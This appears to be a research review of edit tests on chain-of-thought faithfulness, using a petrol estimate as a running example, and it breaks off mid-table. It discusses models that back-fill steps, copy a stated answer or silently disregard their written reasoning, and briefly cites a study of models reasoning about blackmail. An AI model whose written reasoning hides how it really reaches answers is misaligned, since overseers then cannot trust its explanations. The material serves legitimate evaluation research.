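Somov, Chaichuk and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Chain*, ran edit tests on 12 open-weight models from the Qwen 3, Llama 3, Falcon 3 and Gemma 2 families, with 1.7 to 235 billion parameters. In each task, a fixed rule turns the written steps into the answer, so each set of edited steps has one correct answer. In RiceChem, the main numerical case, the model fills in a True/False checklist about a student's chemistry answer and then gives a grade. In AVeriTeC, it answers yes-or-no questions about a claim and then calls the claim supported or refuted. In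 TabFact, it writes a formal query to check a statement against a table and then gives the query's result. In CRUXEval, it lists the values of the variables as a short program runs and then gives the output.

One RiceChem student had to explain why removing each successive electron from silicon takes more energy. The grading checklist had eight items, and the grade was the number marked True. Qwen-3 8B correctly marked seven items True and gave a grade of 7. The researchers changed one True to False and placed the edited checklist at the start of the model's reply, followed by "Final grade (0-8):". The model continued with 6.0, as the rule requires.

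This was a counterfactual edit, which makes a correct step false. When the model fills in the checklist wrongly, Somov and colleagues instead apply a correction, which replaces the model's checklist with the right one. For a weaker student's answer to the same question, the model first gave a 6. Given the correct checklist, which had only two items marked True, it answered 2.0. The paper describes the original 6 as matching the model's checklist, but the printed checklist has at most five items marked True, so the 6 apparently did not follow from the model's marks.

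To catch such cases, the researchers check the answer both before and after the edit. They report three shares:

- F_ID, the share of cases in which the original answer matches the model's own numbers or steps. This is arithmetic coherence, counted over a whole dataset.
- F_OOD, the share in which the new answer matches the edited steps.
- F_Strong, the share in which both hold.

ID and OOD stand for in-distribution and out-of-distribution. The edited steps are out-of-distribution because the model did not produce them. The gap, F_ID − F_Strong, is the share of cases in which the answer matched before the edit and failed to match after it. None of these scores gives partial credit. A grade of 6.5 where the rule requires 6 counts as a failure, so a model with a steady responsiveness of 0.5 would score zero on F_OOD.

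### How often the answers followed

Averaged over all 12 models, the results were as follows. The last column divides F_Strong by F_ID.

| Dataset | F_ID | F_Strong | Coherent answers that followed the edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| RiceChem (grades) | 0.63 | 0.46 | 72% |
| AVeriTeC (claims) | 0.70 | 0.46 | 65% |
| TabFact (tables) | 0.29 | 0.22 | 75% |
| CRUXEval (code) | 0.46 | 0.23 | 49% |

Somov and colleagues report averages of 0.72 and 0.49 for AVeriTeC, but these match their table only if the largest model, Qwen3-235B, is left out. Whether or not it is included, about a third of the verdicts that agreed with the model's own checklist stopped agreeing when the checklist changed, though a coherence check alone would have passed all of them.

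The gap can be misleading when few answers are coherent before the edit. On TabFact, Gemma-2 2B had a gap of only 0.02, but its F_ID was 0.04 and its F_Strong was 0.02, so half of its few coherent answers were no longer coherent after the edit.

Grading produced the best results, at least for large models. Qwen-3 32B had an F_ID of 0.85 and an F_Strong of 0.75, Llama-3.1 70B had 0.70 and 0.64, and Qwen3-235B had 0.83 and 0.70. These three models therefore followed the edit in roughly 84 to 91 per cent of the cases where they had been coherent. The small Llama-3.2 3B had an F_ID of 0.28 and an F_Strong of 0.05. The ranking of the models changed completely on code, where Qwen3-235B had the highest F_ID of any model, 0.74, but an F_Strong of only 0.16.

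Most models followed counterfactual edits more often than corrections. The difference was clearest for grades and tables and smallest for AVeriTeC. Somov and colleagues conclude that an edit disrupts an existing answer more reliably than it repairs a wrong one. If so, a teacher who corrects a checklist can't count on the grade to follow. But the asymmetry may partly reflect which cases get corrected. Corrections arise only where the model got the steps wrong, which probably selects harder questions, and they can require larger changes, such as from 6 to 2 instead of from 7 to 6. For rough estimates, usually nobody knows the correct distance or fuel use, so nearly every edit will be counterfactual.

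### Why a model that can solve the task may ignore the steps

In one of the worked code examples, a function adds 1 to its input and doubles the result. For an input of 3, the correct trace has y = 4 and the output is 8. The researchers change y to 7, so doubling it now gives 14. But the function and the input are still in the prompt, so a model that can run such a short function internally could output either 8, by working from the input, or 14, by working from the edited y.

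Before the edit, the two routes gave the same result, so the model could have used either or both. If the model still answers 8 after the edit, the edited line did not control the output. This doesn't show that the model had already chosen 8 and wrote the original trace to fit it.

The pattern across datasets broadly fits this account. Without a checklist, the models judged 82 per cent of AVeriTeC claims correctly on average, but gave the right RiceChem grade only 27 per cent of the time. A model can often recognise a false claim directly, but the exact grade depends on counting rubric items. On code, Qwen3-235B was the most accurate model (0.71) and followed the edited trace least often (F_OOD 0.17). Llama-3.1 70B was less accurate (0.48) and followed it much more often (F_OOD 0.47).

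Ability can't be the whole explanation, however. On TabFact, the two models that were most accurate when writing queries, Qwen-3 32B and Qwen3-235B, also followed the edits most often. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) tested two versions of a model on 10 arithmetic problems that both solved correctly when they had no reasoning to read. Given a finished chain of thought with a wrong result, the earlier version repeated that result on all 10 problems. The version further along in training repeated it on 7 and gave the right answer on 3.

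Ten problems are very few, but the contrast with the code traces suggests that the kind of edit may matter as much as the model's ability. In the ten problems, the model read a complete chain of thought that another model had written, while in the code example it read a correct trace with one false value.

If this account is right, estimates should respond less to an edit when the total is well known. A model that remembers a country's annual petrol consumption can give that total without using any factors, but it is unlikely to remember the figure for one small town. *Project Ariadne* (Khanzadeh, 2026) reports a difference in that direction. When the first reasoning step of a GPT-4o agent was reversed, the answer stayed essentially the same in more than 90 per cent of factual cases and in 20 per cent of mathematical ones, though the audit covered only 30 chains.

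### Giving the calculation to a tool

Even a model that relies entirely on its checklist can miscount it. To remove this source of error, Somov and colleagues had the models send the checklist or query to a tool, an external program that applied the rule and returned the answer. After an edit, the model had to send the edited version. Somov and colleagues report results for eight models on grades, claims and tables.

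Most of the gaps fell below 0.03. No model's gap stayed above 0.03 on AVeriTeC or above 0.04 on TabFact. The exceptions were small models on RiceChem, where the gap was still 0.26 for Gemma-2 2B and 0.18 for Falcon-3 3B. The researchers attribute these remaining gaps to difficulty in writing a correct tool call.

They conclude that the original gaps came largely from difficulty applying the rule, and less from the models bypassing their own steps. This is plausible for RiceChem, where a model had to give the count straight after the checklist, with no room for working. It is less convincing for AVeriTeC, where the checklist has only one to seven answers. The researchers remark that models there seem to stick with a verdict once they have selected it. With a tool, the model neither does the calculation nor states its own verdict, so the experiment can't separate the two effects.

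To check whether the model can do the arithmetic, the tester gives it the edited numbers without the question, for example by asking only for 400,000 × 60 × 0.08. If the model gets 1.92 million but answers "about 1 million" when the petrol question is present, the wrong answer is not due to an inability to do the arithmetic.

The tool result also provides little evidence about how the model reached its original answers. It shows only that the model can copy an edited checklist into a tool call. Suppose the model had first decided that a claim was false and then filled in the checklist to match. It would copy that checklist just as accurately, and the tool would return "refuted". After an edit, it would copy the edited version too, so the gap would be zero even though the verdict came first. Calculating the final answer in code guarantees that it follows from the numbers, which is a useful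 safeguard, but the model may still have chosen the numbers with an answer in mind.

A smaller gap also does not imply better answers. On AVeriTeC, the verdicts followed the checklists more closely when the tool turned the checklist into a verdict, but the models' average accuracy fell to about 0.50. It was 0.59 with a checklist and no tool, and 0.82 with no checklist.

### Why the tool study starts from larger gaps

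The gaps the tool study starts from do not match the main results. On AVeriTeC, the tool study reports gaps of 0.63 for Qwen-3 8B and 0.62 for Qwen-3 1.7B, but the main table reports 0.41 and 0.17 for the same models, and 0.41 is its largest AVeriTeC gap. On TabFact, the tool study reports gaps of up to 0.25, but the largest in the main table is 0.13.

The paper doesn't explain the difference, but other figures in it suggest that some results come from an earlier round of experiments. The main text of the instruction study, described below, gives an average F_Strong of 0.27 on AVeriTeC over eight models, but the eight models with at most 8 billion parameters average 0.48 in the main table. For RiceChem, both averages are 0.34. In the text, Falcon-3 7B improves from 0.46 to 0.62 on AVeriTeC under stronger instructions, but in the appendix table it drops from 0.76 to 0.70. The ethics statement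 still mentions three datasets, although the paper now has four.

The researchers most likely reran AVeriTeC and TabFact when they added models and a fourth dataset, but left the older figures in the follow-up studies. The near-zero gaps with the tool may well hold up, since every model reached them on two of the three datasets. It is less certain how much the tool reduced the gaps. For Qwen-3 8B on AVeriTeC, the gap without the tool was either 0.63 or 0.41.

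### Telling or training the model to follow the steps

The standard prompt includes no warning that the steps might be edited, so a model may treat a false entry as a mistake and reasonably rely on the question instead. In the petrol example, changing 0.08 to 0.8 litres per km would imply that cars burn 80 litres per 100 km, and a model would be right to ignore that number.

Somov and colleagues tested this explanation with two stronger prompts. In one, they warned the model that the structured steps might have been altered from outside and told it to prefer them in any conflict. In the other, they told it to treat the steps as the ultimate truth, even against common sense. Averaged over the eight smaller models, F_Strong rose from 0.34 to 0.36 on RiceChem and from 0.27 to 0.32 on AVeriTeC, and fell slightly on TabFact. The stronger of the two prompts added almost nothing. The researchers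 conclude that unclear instructions are not the main cause.

Their appendix reports different results for larger models. On AVeriTeC, the strongest prompt raised F_Strong from 0.46 to 0.65 for Qwen-3 14B, from 0.50 to 0.76 for Qwen-3 32B and from 0.59 to 0.75 for Llama-3.1 70B. The gap for Qwen-3 32B shrank from 0.35 to 0.08. Much of these models' apparent neglect of the checklist probably came from sensibly relying on the evidence instead, or from uncertainty about the rule. The AVeriTeC instructions call for a verdict "based on the filled checklist" but never state how the yes-or-no answers combine, so a model has to infer the rule from the worked examples in the prompt.

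Qwen3-235B doesn't fit either pattern. On RiceChem, the strongest prompt raised its F_Strong from 0.70 to 0.86. On code, F_Strong stayed around 0.15, so the model still gave other outputs when explicitly told to trust the trace. On AVeriTeC, its accuracy fell to zero. Random guessing between two verdicts would be right about half the time, so the model was probably writing something that the researchers' program could not read as a verdict. Its low AVeriTeC score under the standard prompt may have the same cause.

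The last follow-up used preference training, which gives a model pairs of responses and makes the preferred one more likely relative to the other. The aim was to teach two models with 8 billion parameters to follow edited steps. Compared with the main table, F_Strong changed as follows:

| Dataset | Qwen-3 8B | Llama-3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| RiceChem | 0.52 → 0.73 | 0.27 → 0.29 |
| AVeriTeC | 0.31 → 0.29 | 0.26 → 0.29 |
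| TabFact | 0.19 → 0.26 | 0.17 → 0.18 |
| CRUXEval | 0.30 → 0.37 | 0.22 → 0.34 |

The abstract calls this a substantial improvement, which is fair for Qwen-3 8B on RiceChem. Most of the other gains are small, and Llama's apparent gain on code varied widely between training runs. On AVeriTeC, checking coherence alone would have made Qwen-3 8B's training look successful. After training, 93 per cent of its verdicts agreed with its own checklist, up from 72 per cent in the main table, but only 29 per cent also agreed after an edit.

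### What it means when the answer follows

A responsiveness of 1 shows that the model uses the distance when the text contains an edited one. We can infer that the original 30 km produced the original answer in the same way only if the model treats edited text as it treated its own. It may instead rely on an edited distance more or less than on one it wrote itself.

The edit test can make the numbers look more important than they were. Suppose the model had settled on a million litres and worked back to 30 km. The tester changes this to 60 km and deletes the rest. The model now has numbers to multiply and no stated total, so it may multiply them and answer 1.9 million. The test would then give a responsiveness of 1 for a back-filled estimate. It shows whether the answer depends on the numbers but doesn't show where the numbers came from, so a hint test is also needed.

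Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane (2026), in *Are Stated Reasoning Steps Causally Load-Bearing?*, estimated how much text edits overstate a model's reliance on its steps. They had Qwen3-4B look up chains of made-up facts, two to six links long, and write down each intermediate result. When they replaced one result in the text, 88.2 per cent of the final answers changed to the one that the replacement implied. In a second test, they left the text alone and replaced the model's internal activations (the numbers it computes as it processes text) where it had stated the result, using activations from a run with a different fact. This changed 76.9 per cent of the answers to the predicted one.

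On matched cases the difference was 11.4 points, and it was largest, at about 20 points, on the easiest chains. Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane suggest that after a text edit, a model may just be rereading a transcript that has become inconsistent. But some of the difference may come from the internal method itself. Even when they used the same technique to alter the original fact in the prompt, only 83 per cent of the answers changed as predicted. Their tasks required lookups but no arithmetic, so the 11 points should not be subtracted from a score on estimates.

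An edit can also make a number look less important than it was if the model would never have written the new value. *Thought Branches* (2025) compared ways of replacing sentences in models' reasoning about whether to blackmail someone or report wrongdoing. Sentences written by hand or taken from other models or contexts had effects close to zero, and the models often ignored or soon overwrote them. Replacements the model generated itself at the same point in the reasoning had much larger effects, and in some cases eliminated the behaviour.

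A tester can apply this to the petrol estimate by having the model rewrite the distance line many times and picking a value it produces, such as 45 km. If the responsiveness is 1 at 45 km and 0 at 300 km, the 300 km figure probably had no effect because it is implausible. If the responsiveness is 0 at both distances, and the old value no longer appears anywhere in the text, the distance had little influence on the answer.

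### Models that reason before they answer

Somov and colleagues switched off the built-in reasoning mode of the Qwen 3 models so that all 12 models were tested under the same conditions. Each model had to answer immediately after the inserted text. With reasoning on, a model could count the checklist properly, which should help it follow an edit, but it could also recheck the entry against the question and overrule it. It is not known which effect would be stronger, and this may differ between grading and code.

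Reasoning would at least show some cases where the model refuses to use the edited number. If the model writes "60 km seems high for a city, so I will use 30" and then answers 960,000 litres, its answer follows from the numbers it finally used. The tester should record this separately from a reply that leaves 60 km unchanged and still answers a million.

The edit test, like asking again from finished reasoning, requires the tester to write into the model's own reply, so the published results come from open-weight models well behind the current best. These results can't safely be extrapolated to stronger models, because the larger models tested followed edits more often on grades, but the largest followed them least often on code.

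## Edit numbers in free-form mathematical reasoning

A grading checklist has one place for each value and one rule for adding the values up. Prose has neither, so scores such as F_ID and F_Strong, which need exactly one correct answer for each set of steps, are harder to apply. Suppose the model answers the petrol question like this:

> The city has about 400,000 cars. Each covers about 30 km a day, so together they drive 12 million km. At 0.08 litres per km, that comes to 960,000 litres. The answer is about 1 million litres.

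The distance appears twice, once as 30 km and once as part of the 12 million. The total also appears twice, as 960,000 and as 1 million. A tester who changes 30 to 60 must decide what to do about the other numbers, and that decision can determine whether the same model looks fully responsive or completely unresponsive.

### Rewrite the later steps or answer at once

As in the earlier edit test, the tester can delete the text after the edited number and let the model write on. In this reply the deleted text includes the fuel use, so the model writes a new figure for that too. If it puts this at 0.04 litres per km, the total comes back to 960,000 and every multiplication is correct. A compensating change of this kind points to back-filling more clearly than an answer that merely stays the same, so the tester should compare the fuel figures in the edited runs with those in the unedited ones.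 (Cars that cover 60 km a day may do more motorway driving and burn slightly less per km, but hardly half as much.)

The alternative is to make the model answer immediately after the edit. Ye, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Evidence for Faithfulness Decay in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, did this with three models of about 7 to 9 billion parameters. They falsified one step, cut everything after it, and measured the margin by which the model preferred the correct answer to the best wrong one:

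loss = 100 × (margin before − margin after) / |margin before|

A loss of 100 means the model no longer prefers the correct answer. On GSM8K, a widely used set of school word problems with whole-number answers, two of the models had average losses above 96, and the loss was greatest at the fifth of six steps. On a set of logic problems, Gemma-2-9B had a loss of −52.5, which means it preferred the correct answer more strongly after the corruption. It also got 99 per cent of these problems right, so it evidently didn't need the steps.

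Cutting the text also removes steps, and their absence may explain part of a loss. A fairer comparison cuts the unedited text at the same point. The model must also do the rest of the calculation without writing it down. After "each covers about 60 km a day", for example, it would have to supply a fuel figure and multiply three factors internally. An immediate answer is therefore informative only once the text contains all the factors. When an answer had several tokens, Ye and colleagues scored only the first, which may be the same for 1 million and 1.9 million.

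The edited number should replace the original in the model's own reply. *Self-Correction Bench* (2025) reports that models correct errors in their own output much less often than errors from outside, with an average "blind spot" of 64.5 per cent. If a tester pastes the edited reasoning into a user message, the model is therefore more likely to criticise the number than to use it.

### Which number to change, and by how much

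It is better to edit an assumption, such as changing 30 km to 60 km, than a calculated result, such as changing 12 million km to 24 million km. Editing the result leaves a false equation in the text, because 400,000 × 30 is still 12 million, and a model that is good at arithmetic may correct it. Editing the assumption only replaces it with another, so there is no arithmetic error to correct.

Most published experiments can't make this distinction cleanly because they use school problems in which the question supplies the inputs, so the model can look back and override either kind of edit. The petrol question doesn't state how far a car travels, so the model can't check an edited distance against it. In this respect, estimates suit an edit test better than school problems do.

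When a tester changes a calculated value, it matters how many copies of it change. *Does CoT-Pass@k Really Check the CoT?* (2026) describes two ways to plant a wrong final answer. One changes only the final answer, which then conflicts with the steps. The other replaces the answer's value wherever it occurs, so the whole text supports the wrong number. The paper uses these edits to test whether a model acting as judge reads the solutions it marks, but they can also show whether a model follows its steps or its last line.

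Each edit should scale the number, for example by doubling it, rather than add a fixed amount, because adding 3 turns 30 km into 33 but barely changes 400,000 cars. To keep out implausible numbers, Ye and colleagues discarded any arithmetic edit that raised the text's perplexity, a measure of how improbable the text is under the model, by more than half.

### The experiments of 2023

Lanham, Chen and colleagues ran the best-known early tests in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023), using a 175-billion-parameter Anthropic model and eight sets of multiple-choice questions. In the truncation test, they cut the reasoning off after each sentence in turn, asked the model for its answer, and counted how often it matched the answer from the complete reasoning. In the other test, a separate model rewrote one sentence to contain a mistake, and the original model then regenerated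 the remaining steps and answered.

They summarised each test as the area over a curve, which is roughly the average share of answers that changed. Five of the eight sets show the range:

| Questions | Truncation | Inserted mistake | Accuracy without → with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| AQuA (algebra) | 0.44 | 0.52 | 28% → 43% |
| LogiQA (logic) | 0.26 | 0.31 | 42% → 43% |
| MMLU (57 school and university subjects) | 0.12 | 0.21 | 68% → 71% |
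| HellaSwag (finishing a text) | 0.12 | 0.23 | 71% → 66% |
| ARC Easy (school science) | 0.02 | 0.07 | 96% → 96% |

The reasoning changed the model's answer more than 60 per cent of the time on algebra, but less than 10 per cent on easy science questions. The logic questions show that an answer can depend on the reasoning even when the reasoning hardly improves accuracy.

One of the algebra examples also shows a weakness of multiple-choice questions. The correct calculation takes 24 per cent of 30 per cent, which is 7.2 per cent. After the mistake changed 24 to 20, the model worked out 6 per cent, which was not among the options, and picked 4.67 per cent. The original answer of 7.2 was slightly nearer to 6, so a model that used the edited number and then chose the nearest option would have returned its old answer and seemed to ignore the edit. Questions that ask for an estimate avoid this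 problem because they have no list of options.

Lanham and colleagues also reported that larger models gave less faithful reasoning on most tasks. They based this on a simpler test than the edits, comparing the answers that models of several sizes gave with and without reasoning. On seven of the eight sets, a 13-billion-parameter model changed its answer more often than the 175-billion-parameter one. But a capable model may reach the right answer both ways, and the two answers will then agree even if the written steps fully determined one of them. The comparison therefore shows that the larger model needed its reasoning less, but not whether it used the reasoning it wrote.

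A smaller experiment in the same year edited numbers in GPT-4's solutions to 100 GSM8K problems. The researcher took the solutions that ended in a correct answer, raised or lowered one randomly chosen number in each by up to 3, deleted everything after it and had the model continue from there. A model that strictly followed its written steps would nearly always have got these problems wrong. GPT-4 still answered 68 per cent correctly, and GPT-3.5 answered 33 per cent correctly.

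On problems that GPT-4 could solve only with written working, 65 per cent of the altered solutions still reached the correct answer, so it had not simply known the answers. It may have taken the altered number for a typing error, or found the true value in the question or elsewhere in its own text. When a number appears several times, changing one copy may have little effect. The result does not show why changing a single digit often failed to change the answer.

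### Recovery in newer models

Reasoning models, which developers train to write long working before they answer, recover from edits even more readily. Von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026), in *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*, tested nine open-weight reasoning models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters on 600 competition problems that all nine could solve. They interrupted each model's own reasoning at one of five points and made one of seven changes, such as inserting a wrong step, an invented mathematical fact, a paragraph from Wikipedia or random characters. The model then continued from the edited reasoning eight times, and it counted as having recovered if at least five continuations reached the right answer.

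Most models recovered almost completely from most insertions. The smallest model did worst, and early insertions did more harm than late ones. Two of the 32-billion-parameter models still recovered more than 99 per cent of the time after five wrong steps, with some of their own reasoning between the steps. However, some of the planted errors may not have been errors. In the paper's example of a wrong step, 500 plus the unknown number is 12 less than nine times that number, which is exactly the relationship given in the problem. Lanham and colleagues likewise estimated that about 80 per cent or more, but not all, of their inserted mistakes were plausible. If a language model writes the edits, someone needs to check them.

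Just after most insertions, the models expressed doubt more often, with phrases such as "Wait, no, that's not quite right". The share of sentences expressing doubt jumped from about 15 per cent in undisturbed reasoning, then returned to normal within about five sentences. Rewording the reasoning without changing its content cut the share to around 7 per cent and lowered accuracy more consistently than any other change, including planted errors. A tester should therefore change only the number and keep the wording around it.

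Aravindan and Kejriwal (2026), in *Fragile Thoughts*, compared types of error by giving 13 models the opening steps of a GSM8K solution, with or without a flaw, and having them finish it. Two of the five flaws concern numbers directly. One is an equation with a wrong result, and the other is a correct result in a different unit, such as 9,600 seconds instead of 160 minutes. The table gives accuracy without and with the flaw for six of the models.

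| Model | Wrong result | Changed unit |
|---|---|---|
| Ministral 3B | 80% → 22% | 83% → 50% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 95% → 39% | 85% → 74% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 96% → 61% | 87% → 80% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 98% → 73% | 97% → 77% |
| GPT-5.2 | 99% → 92% | 99% → 91% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 98% → 99% | 100% → 98% |

Averaged over all 13 models, a wrong result lowered accuracy by 18 percentage points and a changed unit by 9. A false equation attributed to the author of the problem lowered it by 3 points, missing steps by 2, and irrelevant additions by less than 1. The drop for changed units is partly due to the marking, since a model that was asked for minutes and answers "9600" is marked wrong even though it used the edited step correctly and gave the right length of time in another unit.

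Aravindan and Kejriwal treat a small drop in accuracy as a strength, which it is for someone who wants right answers. In an edit test, however, it means that the edited number did not control the answer. Claude Sonnet 4.5 would score close to zero on responsiveness here, and Ministral 3B much higher, but nobody would conclude from this that the larger model back-fills its school arithmetic. Many of the planted results were also absurd. One solution contained 40 − 7 = 89, and another gave three quarters of 4,000 as −8,528. A model that rejects such a line might still accept a plausible edit, such as a car that travels 60 km a day.

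### When the last line overrides the steps

An edit test can also go wrong because the text still contains a stated answer. Garcia (2026), in *The Last Word Often Wins*, gave open-weight models finished GSM8K solutions in which every step was correct but the last line, "The answer is ...", gave a wrong number. The main results are for Qwen 2.5-3B and come from two samples:

| What the model was given | Problems | Correct | Followed the wrong line |
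|---|---|---|---|
| Correct steps, correct last line | 500 | 97% | – |
| Correct steps, wrong last line | 500 | 28% | 63% |
| The question alone | 500 | 6% | – |
| Correct steps, last line removed | 200 | 58% | – |

The model could rarely solve the problems from the question alone, but could solve more than half from the steps. When the last line contradicted the steps, however, it usually repeated the last line. In the sample of 200, wording the wrong line more strongly raised the share of answers that followed it to 87 per cent.

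The 58 per cent shouldn't be compared too closely with the 28, because the samples differ. The 58 per cent also depends on what replaces the missing line. Accuracy was between 61 and 75 per cent with three neutral closing sentences, and 96 per cent with another placeholder on 300 problems. In all of these runs, the model was far more accurate with the steps alone than with the question alone.

Garcia then varied the steps and the last line separately, again with Qwen 2.5-3B. Wrong steps followed by a correct last line gave 95 per cent accuracy. When the last line was wrong, accuracy was 40 per cent with correct steps and 2 per cent with wrong ones. The last line mattered most, but the steps also affected the answer.

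This can badly mislead a tester who edits steps in place and keeps the rest of the text. When Garcia corrupted the first, middle or final third of the solutions, accuracy went from 97 per cent to 98, 97 and 21 per cent. The final third contained the answer line, so the drop to 21 per cent does not show that the model does all its important reasoning at the end. In a version without that line, accuracy started at 96 per cent and fell to 94, 90 and 92 per cent, which made the middle third slightly the most sensitive.

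Garcia presents this as a re-run of Lanham and colleagues' protocol, but Lanham and colleagues deleted the text after an inserted mistake and let the model rewrite it. This removed the old answer line before the model answered, so the problem applies more directly to studies that keep the later text.

The effect shrinks in larger models, but how fast depends on the model family and the wording. On the same 100 problems in the same format, Qwen 2.5 followed the wrong line in 59 per cent of cases at 7 billion parameters, 6 per cent at 14 billion and 1 per cent at 32 billion. The newer Qwen3 models, tested with the more strongly worded line, followed it in 73 per cent of cases at 8 billion and 48 per cent at 14 billion. Garcia also reports 100 per cent for Qwen 2.5-7B with that wording, but this figure counts answers with a stray minus sign, such as −260 for 260, as following the line. Without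 those answers it is 30 per cent, although the model gave no correct answers under either count. Garcia tested nothing above 32 billion parameters, so the size of the effect in current large models is unknown.

The effect also occurs when the model reads its own reasoning. Qwen 2.5-3B followed a wrong last line in 69 per cent of cases when it had written the preceding steps itself. It had needed those steps to reach an answer, since it could seldom answer when Garcia stopped it after the first one. But when it read the finished text, it usually followed the stated answer rather than the calculation.

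### A model that copies its last number

*The Readout Shortcut* (Liu, 2026) examined the same stage in three models with 1 to 3 billion parameters (Qwen2.5-1.5B, Llama-3.2-1B and Gemma-2-2B). When the models solved GSM8K problems freely, the final answer equalled the last number in the reasoning about 97 per cent of the time. The two matched nearly as often on problems the models got wrong: 94.5 per cent of the time for Qwen, 95.7 for Llama and 90.5 for Gemma.

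Liu takes the match on wrong answers as a sign of copying. By itself it is weak evidence, because a model that honestly calculates a wrong total, writes it down and then reports it will produce the same match. The edits are more convincing. Liu took problems that each model had solved, changed numbers in the reasoning, and made the model answer at once:

| Reasoning the model was given | Qwen | Llama | Gemma |
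|---|---|---|---|
| Intermediate numbers wrong, correct answer still present | 100% | 99% | 58% |
| Intermediate numbers right, answer replaced by a wrong one | 8% | 8% | 1% |
| Intermediate numbers right, text cut before the answer | 40% | 18% | 6% |
| No reasoning | 11% | 2% | 1% |

The figures are shares of correct answers. Gemma reached only 60 per cent with its reasoning untouched, because the test format suited it badly. Wrong intermediate numbers made almost no difference when the correct answer was left in place. When a wrong number replaced the answer, correct intermediate numbers hardly helped, and Qwen and Llama copied the wrong number more than 90 per cent of the time. The models did better with the number removed than with a wrong one. They could therefore finish some of the calculations, mostly those with a single operation left, but didn't do so when there was a total to copy.

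Suppose a model like this writes the petrol estimate by multiplying its way to 960,000 litres and then copying that number into its answer. The recomputed answer is also 960,000, so the estimate passes the coherence check. If a tester changes 30 km to 60 km and leaves the rest of the text alone, the answer stays at 960,000. If the tester instead changes only the 960,000 in the reasoning to 700,000, the answer becomes 700,000. The model doesn't use the number of cars, the distance or the fuel use when it gives its answer.

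The earlier numbers may have determined the answer one sentence before it, when the model wrote 960,000. Editing the distance in place can't show this, because the product is already on the page. Keeping the edited distance, deleting everything after it and letting the model continue would test this. If the model then writes 24 million km and 1.92 million litres and copies the new total, its estimate depends on the distance, even though its last step is only copying.

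The wording around a number affects whether a model copies it. When Liu added a wrong number after the correct answer, Qwen copied it 89 per cent of the time after "the answer is", 45 per cent of the time when the number stood alone and 21 per cent of the time after "Note:". Models with 7 to 8 billion parameters copied such numbers much less often, about 10 per cent of the time for Qwen and between 5 and 32 per cent for Llama. Garcia found that Qwen 2.5-7B followed a wrong last line far more often than 10 per cent of the time. We therefore can't assume that a copying rate measured with one format holds for another, even for the same model.

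### Telling a repair from a disregarded number

Responsiveness is zero when a model notices a planted error, corrects it and returns to its old answer, but also when the model never used the number. Someone has to read the continuation to tell these cases apart.

In worked examples from Aravindan and Kejriwal, models either follow an edited number or replace it, with or without saying so. In one, a boy's buttons should add up to 42 + 14 = 56, but the edited text has 54. GPT-4o-mini followed the edit, halving 54 to get 27 instead of 28. In another, the calculation of Carmen's money reads 40 − 7 = 89 dollars. Gemini 3 Flash used 33 and noted that the 89 was a typo. Mistral Large wrote that it would review the solution and correct any mistakes, then used 33 without mentioning the 89.

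For the petrol estimate with 30 km changed to 60 km, the possible continuations are:

| What the model writes next | How to record it |
|---|---|
| Uses 60 km and answers about 2 million | Followed the edit |
| Calls 60 km too high, uses 30 and answers about 1 million | Open correction |
| Uses 30 km without comment and answers about 1 million | Unannounced correction |
| Keeps 60 km, halves the fuel use and answers about 1 million | Compensation |
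| Keeps 60 km and answers about 1 million with no working that leads there | Silent disregard |

Recomputing the answer from the model's last value for each factor separates most of these cases. If the model corrected the edited number, openly or without saying so, its answer matches the revised numbers, so the reasoning may be sound and the model may just not have used the edited value. If the model silently disregarded the edit, its answer doesn't match any numbers in the text. After compensation, the answer also matches the recomputed value, so the tester needs the fuel figures from the unedited runs to identify those cases.

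*Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) counts silent error correction as a form of unfaithfulness because the answer must have come from computation outside the written steps. That is right about the edited text, but the model may still have used its original 30 km after rejecting the 60 internally. *Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Yuan, Su and colleagues, 2026) gives some support for this possibility. The researchers could use a model's internal activity to rank correct reasoning above incorrect reasoning 95 per cent of the time, while the model's stated confidence was nearly the same for both (4.87 and 4.55 out of 5). A model's internal activity can therefore signal an error that its written reasoning doesn't mention. But all their attempts to fix errors using this signal failed, so it may not cause silent corrections.

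Moving the edited number into the question can help settle such cases. The tester asks for the city's petrol use "assuming that each car covers 60 km a day" and compares the answer with the one the model gave after the planted edit. The model now has no reason to treat the 60 as a mistake. If it answers about 2 million but stayed at 1 million after the planted edit, it probably rejected the planted number. If it answers 1 million in both cases, and can do the multiplication when asked for that alone, the distance has little influence on its total.

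The tester can also add the word "Wait" after the edited sentence. In *Self-Correction Bench*, this reduced the blind spot by 89 per cent on average. If the model then rejects the 60 km, it had grounds for a correction that it hadn't written down. Adding "Wait" can also lead the model to reject correct numbers, so the tester should add it to the unedited text as well and check whether the model rejects 30 km as often as it rejects 60 km.

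Longer reasoning can also be a sign of repair. For eight of the nine models that von Recum and colleagues tested, a wrong step lengthened the reasoning by 9 to 32 per cent. But a harmless step from another model lengthened it by up to 14 per cent, so extra length is mainly a reason to read the continuation closely. If the model's reasoning is hidden, it can't be checked for repair, and an unchanged answer should be recorded as unexplained.

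### Three controls for the petrol estimate

Garcia proposes three controls for any study that corrupts written reasoning: asking the question without the reasoning, describing where the text states its answer, and editing every position. These controls also apply to estimates, with small changes.

**The question alone.** Garcia requires accuracy with the reasoning to be clearly higher than accuracy without it. Nobody knows the true petrol figure, so a tester has to use agreement among repeated answers instead. The tester asks the model for a number without any working, say 20 times. If 16 of the replies are close to 1 million litres, the model can produce that total without the factors, and an answer that stays at 1 million after an edit is weak evidence of anything. If the replies range from 200,000 to 5 million, an unchanged answer is much harder to explain. This control matters less when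 the answer follows the edit, because a model that gives 1 million when asked directly but 1.92 million after reading 60 km has clearly used the distance.

**The answer format.** The tester lists every place where the text gives the total or something close to it. Here those are "960,000 litres", "about 1 million litres" and "12 million km", which is one multiplication away from the total. Cutting the text after the distance removes all three, but if the reply opens with "Roughly 1 million litres", that figure remains because it comes before the edit.

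**Every position.** The tester doubles each number in turn, once with the later text deleted for the model to rewrite and once with it left in place. Suppose the model calculates as it writes but copies the last total when asked for its answer. If it also accepts every edit, the results should look like this:

| Number doubled | Later text rewritten | Later text kept |
|---|---|---|
| 400,000 cars | About 2 million | About 1 million |
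| 30 km | About 2 million | About 1 million |
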